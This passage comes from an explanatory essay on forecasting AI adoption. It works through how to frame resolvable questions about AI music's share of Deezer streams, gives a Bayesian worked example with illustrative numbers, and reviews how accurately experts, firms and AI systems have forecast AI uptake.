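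Post-editing can also disappear quickly. If Chinese companies stopped checking half of the 40% of tasks that people now correct, the share done by machines alone would rise from 30% to 50% without any improvement in the technology. The Financial Times was told that more companies are skipping the check because they are satisfied with the machine's version. Zimmerman, whose translators correct AI drafts for Wikipedia, told the BBC that the whole industry is tempted to drop human review, though he concluded that his own organisation's texts can't be published without it.

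The main reason to keep a human check is that AI translations still contain errors. Three in four of the corrections in Zimmerman's study fixed mistakes that the AI had introduced, and 5–6% of the errors changed the meaning. Carol Bereuter, a medical translator, has seen an AI turn the symbol for "micro" into "milli", which would make a dose a thousand times too high. She finds such mistakes harder to spot now that the text around them reads naturally. Medical and legal clients have good reason to keep paying for a check, while a shop translating its product list may not, so a forecaster should estimate separately for each kind of text how much post-editing will remain.

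## Turning the evidence into a probability

Whether AI music will be "more than a niche" is not yet a question anyone can answer. The forecaster first has to choose a unit, a source, a threshold and a date, for example:

*Will fully AI-generated tracks make up at least 5% of genuine streams on Deezer, over a full calendar quarter ending by 31 December 2030, according to the first figure that Deezer publishes for that quarter?*

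Genuine streams are those that Deezer doesn't classify as fraudulent, so fake plays are excluded from both the AI streams and the total. A second question, with a 50% threshold, covers dominance.

Deezer's current reporting couldn't settle either question. If it announces in 2030 that AI tracks get "5–8%" of streams and that "up to 70%" of those are fraudulent, the genuine share could be anywhere from about 1.5% to almost 8%. The forecaster has to decide in advance how to resolve such a case, for instance by voiding the question unless Deezer publishes enough to calculate the genuine share.

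Small differences in a question's wording can decide its answer. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a new song with AI-generated vocals be streamed over 10 million* (2023) counted any song that credited an AI as a performer. The crowd of 117 forecasters ended at 71% for yes. The question resolved yes, but on a song by Aespa, a K-pop group of human singers, with an AI-generated guest called Naevis. The organisers resolved it late because they first had to investigate how the group had made the song.

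In 2023 the State of AI Report, an annual review by an investor, predicted that an AI-generated song would reach the top ten of Billboard's Hot 100 or a Spotify chart within a year, and it later marked the prediction correct. Yet in August 2026, the 911 forecasters answering Metaculus' *Will an AI-created song chart in the top 20* gave a 26% chance that one would reach the top 20 of the Hot 100 before 2027. That forecast and the report's verdict can both be reasonable only if the two questions accept different charts or different songs. The forecasters also noted a report that Billboard had blocked an AI song from the Hot 100, so Billboard's decisions can change the answer.

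Good Judgment Open's *What will be the difference in the artificial intelligence (AI) model adoption* is a better template. It asks how far OpenAI will lead Anthropic in adoption among American businesses in April 2026, names the index that supplies the figures, and explains exactly how to download them. It also gives the lead a year earlier, 24.07 percentage points, and uses the data "as first reported", so a later revision can't change the result.

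### A worked forecast with illustrative numbers

The probabilities in this example are illustrative. Suppose AI music has 0.5% of genuine streams, a round figure within the range of estimates for Deezer. The starting probabilities for the highest share it ever reaches are 60% for a niche (below 5%), 25% for a minority share (5–50%) and 15% for dominance (over 50%). The 15% is near the low end of the 10–40% range that the record of earlier substitutes supports.

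The forecaster then adjusts these chances with Bayes' rule. For each outcome, they estimate the *likelihood*, the chance of seeing the new evidence if that outcome is true. They multiply each starting chance by its likelihood, then divide each product by the sum of all three.

Suppose first that the share doubled in the past year. A substitute on its way to 4% and one on its way to 80% both double early on, so a doubling is nearly as likely for one as for the other. If its likelihood is 0.7 for a niche and 0.8 for the other two outcomes, the chances move only to 57%, 27% and 16%. The rest of the example ignores this change because it is small.

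Now suppose a survey finds high repeat use, meaning that most people who try AI music are still playing it months later.

| Outcome | Starting chance | Likelihood of high repeat use | Product | Revised chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niche, below 5% | 60% | 0.2 | 0.12 | 39% |
| Minority, 5–50% | 25% | 0.4 | 0.10 | 32% |
| Dominance, over 50% | 15% | 0.6 | 0.09 | 29% |
| Sum | 100% | | 0.31 | 100% |

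The likelihoods for a niche and for dominance are both strictly between 0 and 1, because a small product can have devoted users and an early version of a successful product can be poor enough to drive people away.

If the survey found low repeat use instead, the likelihoods would be 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and the chances would become 70%, 22% and 9%. A forecaster who would raise the estimate if repeat use were high has to lower it if repeat use is low. Nobody seems to have published data on repeat use of AI music, so the starting chances remain unchanged for now.

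A second sign adds much less evidence if it mostly repeats the first. Another sign with the same likelihoods as repeat use, and independent of it, would raise the chance of dominance from 29% to 46%. But if the second sign is that users spend many hours a week on AI music, the estimate should hardly change, because people who keep coming back usually do that whatever the final share turns out to be. For each outcome, the forecaster should estimate how likely the second sign is given that the first has already appeared.

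The result also depends heavily on the starting probabilities. If dominance starts at 10% and a niche at 65%, the same survey result raises dominance to 21%. If dominance starts at 40% and a niche at 35%, it rises to 59%. The 38-point gap between these two results is larger than the change the survey result makes in either case, which is 11 points in the first and 19 in the second.

### Adding a date

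The 29% is the chance that AI music ever passes half of streams. Rising from 0.5% to half takes 7.6 doublings of the odds, so getting there in the four years to the end of 2030 would require a doubling about every six months.

After digital cameras and music streaming each reached 1% of their markets, their market-share odds doubled about every ten months for cameras and every 21 months for streaming. Coding agents have grown faster than either, but most substitutes that eventually dominate would take more than four years to do so. The third column gives the forecaster's guess at the chance that dominance comes within four years, assuming it comes at all.

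| By the end of | Odds doubling time needed | Chance it comes in time, if it comes | Chance of dominance by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 6 months | 15% | 4% |
| 2034 | 13 months | 45% | 13% |
| 2040 | 22 months | 80% | 23% |
| Any date | – | 100% | 29% |

Those figures assume the good survey result. Without it, the chance of dominance by the end of 2030 is 15% of 15%, or about 2%.

The 5% threshold is much easier to reach because it takes 3.4 doublings from 0.5%, or one every 14 months. If half of the cases that ever pass 5% do so by the end of 2030, the probability for the Deezer question is half of 40%, or 20%. It would rise to about 31% after the good survey result.

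### When to change the forecast

It helps to choose which readings to track in advance, because almost any news about AI music can seem important when it appears. The most direct reading would be AI's share of genuine streams, if Deezer starts publishing it. If each reading could be wrong by a fifth in either direction, and the errors are independent, the margin of error for the change between two readings is about 28%. A rise from 0.5% to 0.6% is within that margin, but a rise to 0.8% is well outside it. If the odds double every year, readings have to be at least four or five months apart for the growth to exceed the margin.

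Even a real rise from 0.5% to 1% hardly changes the probabilities of the three outcomes. Passing 5% matters much more because it rules out a niche. Dominance started at 15% and the other remaining outcome at 25%, so the probability of dominance would rise to 15/40, or 38%, before any other evidence.

A useful second measure is the percentage of new Deezer subscribers whose playlists already contain an AI track. It was 57% in October 2026, from more than 53,000 people, so the sampling error is under half a percentage point. A rise to 60% next October would be far outside that error but would still reflect little growth in AI's share of saved tracks. If AI tracks are spread at random and playlists stay the same size, that share would have grown by less than a tenth. Doubling it would raise the percentage of subscribers to about 82%.

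A third reading compares how many people have tried AI music with how much of it they play. In a Deezer and Ipsos survey reported in November 2026, 32% of people said they had never listened to fully AI-generated music, down from 39% a year earlier. If more people try it while its share of genuine streams stays flat, they aren't coming back to it, which would lower the estimate. Deezer's published range for that share, 1–3%, is too wide to tell yet whether it is flat. The survey answers are also rough, since most people can't recognise AI music.

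Several other developments would lower the estimate.

- *A flat share for two years.* If the likelihoods are 0.6 for a niche and 0.3 for the other two, the chance of dominance falls from 15% to 9%. It doesn't fall further because many household appliances sold poorly for years before they took off.
- *Heavy use of Deezer's filter.* If a large part of the 41% of streaming users in the survey who want to filter out AI music actually do so once the switch arrives, the stated dislike is real. If hardly anyone does, the forecaster should give less weight to such surveys.
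- *Tighter rules.* Deezer has mentioned removing AI tracks or stopping payments for them as possible future steps, according to Wendel. Either would reduce the reason to upload them, though listeners could still use the apps that generate songs.
- *A turn in public opinion where it has not yet shown up in listening.* The share of Americans who see AI as a valuable tool for musicians fell by 17 points in a year, to 37%. Even with only about 1,100 people per country, chance would rarely produce a change of more than four or five points.

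A change in the detector or the definition of an AI track is a reason to restart the series but not to change the forecast.

### How forecasters have done on AI adoption

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest regular source of expert forecasts, known as LEAP. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the panel's 339 experts every month. One question is what percentage of American work hours will involve help from generative AI. The median expert expected 4% in 2025, 8% in 2027 and 18% in 2030, while the median member of the public expected 10% in 2030.

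The first of these forecasts was too low. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares it with a measured 5.7%. The survey gave the experts a baseline of 2% for November 2024, which a later version of the underlying study raised to 4.1%, the middle of a range from 1.6% to 6.6%. Going from 2% to 4% in a year doubles the odds, whereas measured use grew by about two-thirds of a doubling a year. The panel therefore expected faster growth than happened, but its forecast was still too low because it started from a baseline that was too low.

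That miss may be a case of *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists it among the weaknesses of expert surveys, along with question wording and the choice of respondents. Anchoring is another reason for forecasters to check the current share before arguing about the growth rate.

The later forecasts have not resolved yet. The panel's medians imply that the odds will double about every 23 months until 2027 and every 27 months after that. If the odds keep doubling every 18 months, the measured pace, the share would be about 15% at the end of 2027, nearly twice the panel's median. Traders in *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027? [LEAP]*, a play-money market on the same question, put a 52% chance on a share below 10% and a 14% chance on a share below 5%, which would be below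 the 2025 level.

Companies have predicted their own use of AI fairly well. The US Census Bureau asks firms whether they use AI and whether they expect to in six months. Highfill and Samuels compared the two answers for 2023 to 2026 in *AI Expectations and Outcomes* and found that adoption was at first slower than firms expected, then briefly faster, and more recently close to expectations. TechInformed reports that in the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by over a quarter in six months, and it grew by 14%. It also reports that in late 2025, over 20% expected to be using AI six months later, and just over 21% were.

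Firms' predictions of their AI use were off by no more than two percentage points on average, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, though the error varied greatly by industry. An error of two points is small relative to a share of 21%, but it would be a third of the share in 2024, when the Federal Reserve (2026) figures imply that about 6% of firms used AI. Firms also know their own plans and predict only six months ahead, so their accuracy is weak evidence about how accurate a four-year forecast would be.

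| Forecast | Who made it | Forecast figure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work hours with AI help, US, 2025 | Expert panel | 4% | 5.7% |
| Growth in share of US firms using AI, six months from the third quarter of 2023 | The firms | Over a quarter | 14% |
| Share of US firms using AI, second quarter of 2026 | The firms | Over 20% | Just over 21% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
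| Song with AI vocals passes 10 million Spotify streams before June 2024 | Online crowd | 71% chance | Yes |
| Work hours with AI help, US, 2030 | Expert panel | 18% | Still open |

The revenue forecast comes from Todd's review. *Superforecasters* are people researchers picked for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. Todd found that, among the specialists, they had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts had done better, and only the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic. Todd thinks it would have worked fairly well to assume that whatever the company heads promised in six months would take six to eighteen. Much of the review concerns what AI can do, where the forecasters' errors were larger than for adoption.

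The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores 38 forecasts that 169 experts and superforecasters made in a 2022 tournament. They badly underestimated AI test results but overestimated new green technology, including machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air. The median superforecaster expected these machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes in 2024 and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but they captured 0.01 million. The lesson that forecasters are too cautious about new technology would therefore be wrong for a technology that needs large plants and has few paying customers.

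Individual participants in that tournament failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The group's median was much more accurate than a typical member, but it still didn't beat the trend rule. A forecaster working from a small market share should first calculate what both rules predict and write down a reason for departing from them. Asking several people for estimates before they talk to each other also helps.

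The longest forecasts can't be checked yet because none of their dates has arrived. Metaculus' *By 2050, will at least 25% of Year-End Billboard Hot 100 songs* (2022) stood at 65% in late 2024 for AI being the main composer of that many songs, with 86 forecasters and a range from 42% to 83%. Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* has median forecasts for the change in American employment of +1% by 2027, -0.5% by 2030 and -4% by 2035. These employment forecasts concern lost work rather than market share.

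AI systems now offer an inexpensive second opinion. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but that researchers still need to learn how far this carries over to unusual ones, such as what would happen if some other event occurred. One such question is whether AI music would pass 5% if Deezer began recommending it.

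### False precision

The 29% is calculated from guesses, though it looks like a measurement. Nobody measured the 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 in the table, and different starting chances gave answers from 21% to 59%. Forecasting sites can make this false precision worse. Metaculus' *What percentage of business leaders will describe their deployment of AI* (2025) displayed an estimate of 75.4% for 2029 based on three forecasters.

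A median can also hide deep disagreement. Murphy and colleagues asked their panel how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. The median was 60%, but a quarter of the experts gave more than 81% and another quarter gave less than 30%. (According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.) Across the panel's questions, about half of the total variation came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

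The usual argument for stating a probability is that nobody can score a vague forecast. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going. If such analysts speak only of "serious risks" or "real potential", each can claim afterwards to have been right.

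A forecast stated as a probability can be scored. The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, so lower is better. A forecast of 20% scores 0.04 if the event doesn't happen and 0.64 if it does, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. One result proves little, since events with a 20% chance do happen. Scores over many questions help distinguish skilled forecasters from unskilled ones, and a long record also shows whether events given a 20% chance happen about a fifth of the time. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that collective forecasts on about a million questions generally matched how often the events happened, though with consistent bias in some highly consequential areas.

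The reply works less well for a question that closes in 2030, because the score comes too late to improve anything before then. A forecaster can add questions that close sooner, such as whether the Deezer playlist figure will pass 65% in October 2027. Good scores on these are evidence of skill over one year, but not necessarily over ten. In the 2022 tournament, short-term accuracy barely correlated with people's beliefs about risks by 2100, so it did little to show whose long-range views to trust.

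Even a rough numerical forecast lets readers find mistakes that a verbal one would hide. SemiAnalysis forecast that Claude Code would write over 20% of daily commits by the end of 2026. Because the forecast had a threshold and a date, people could see that its unit was unclear. CISAC's forecast for AI music in 2028 gives a share of streaming revenue, so anyone can calculate the growth it requires.

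The objection does justify rounding and showing the range. The worked example is better reported as "about 30%, or 20–60% with other reasonable starting points" than as 29%. The forecaster should also publish the starting chances and likelihoods, so that a critic who thinks high repeat use is common among niche products can change that likelihood from 0.2 to 0.4, which lowers the chance of dominance to 21%.
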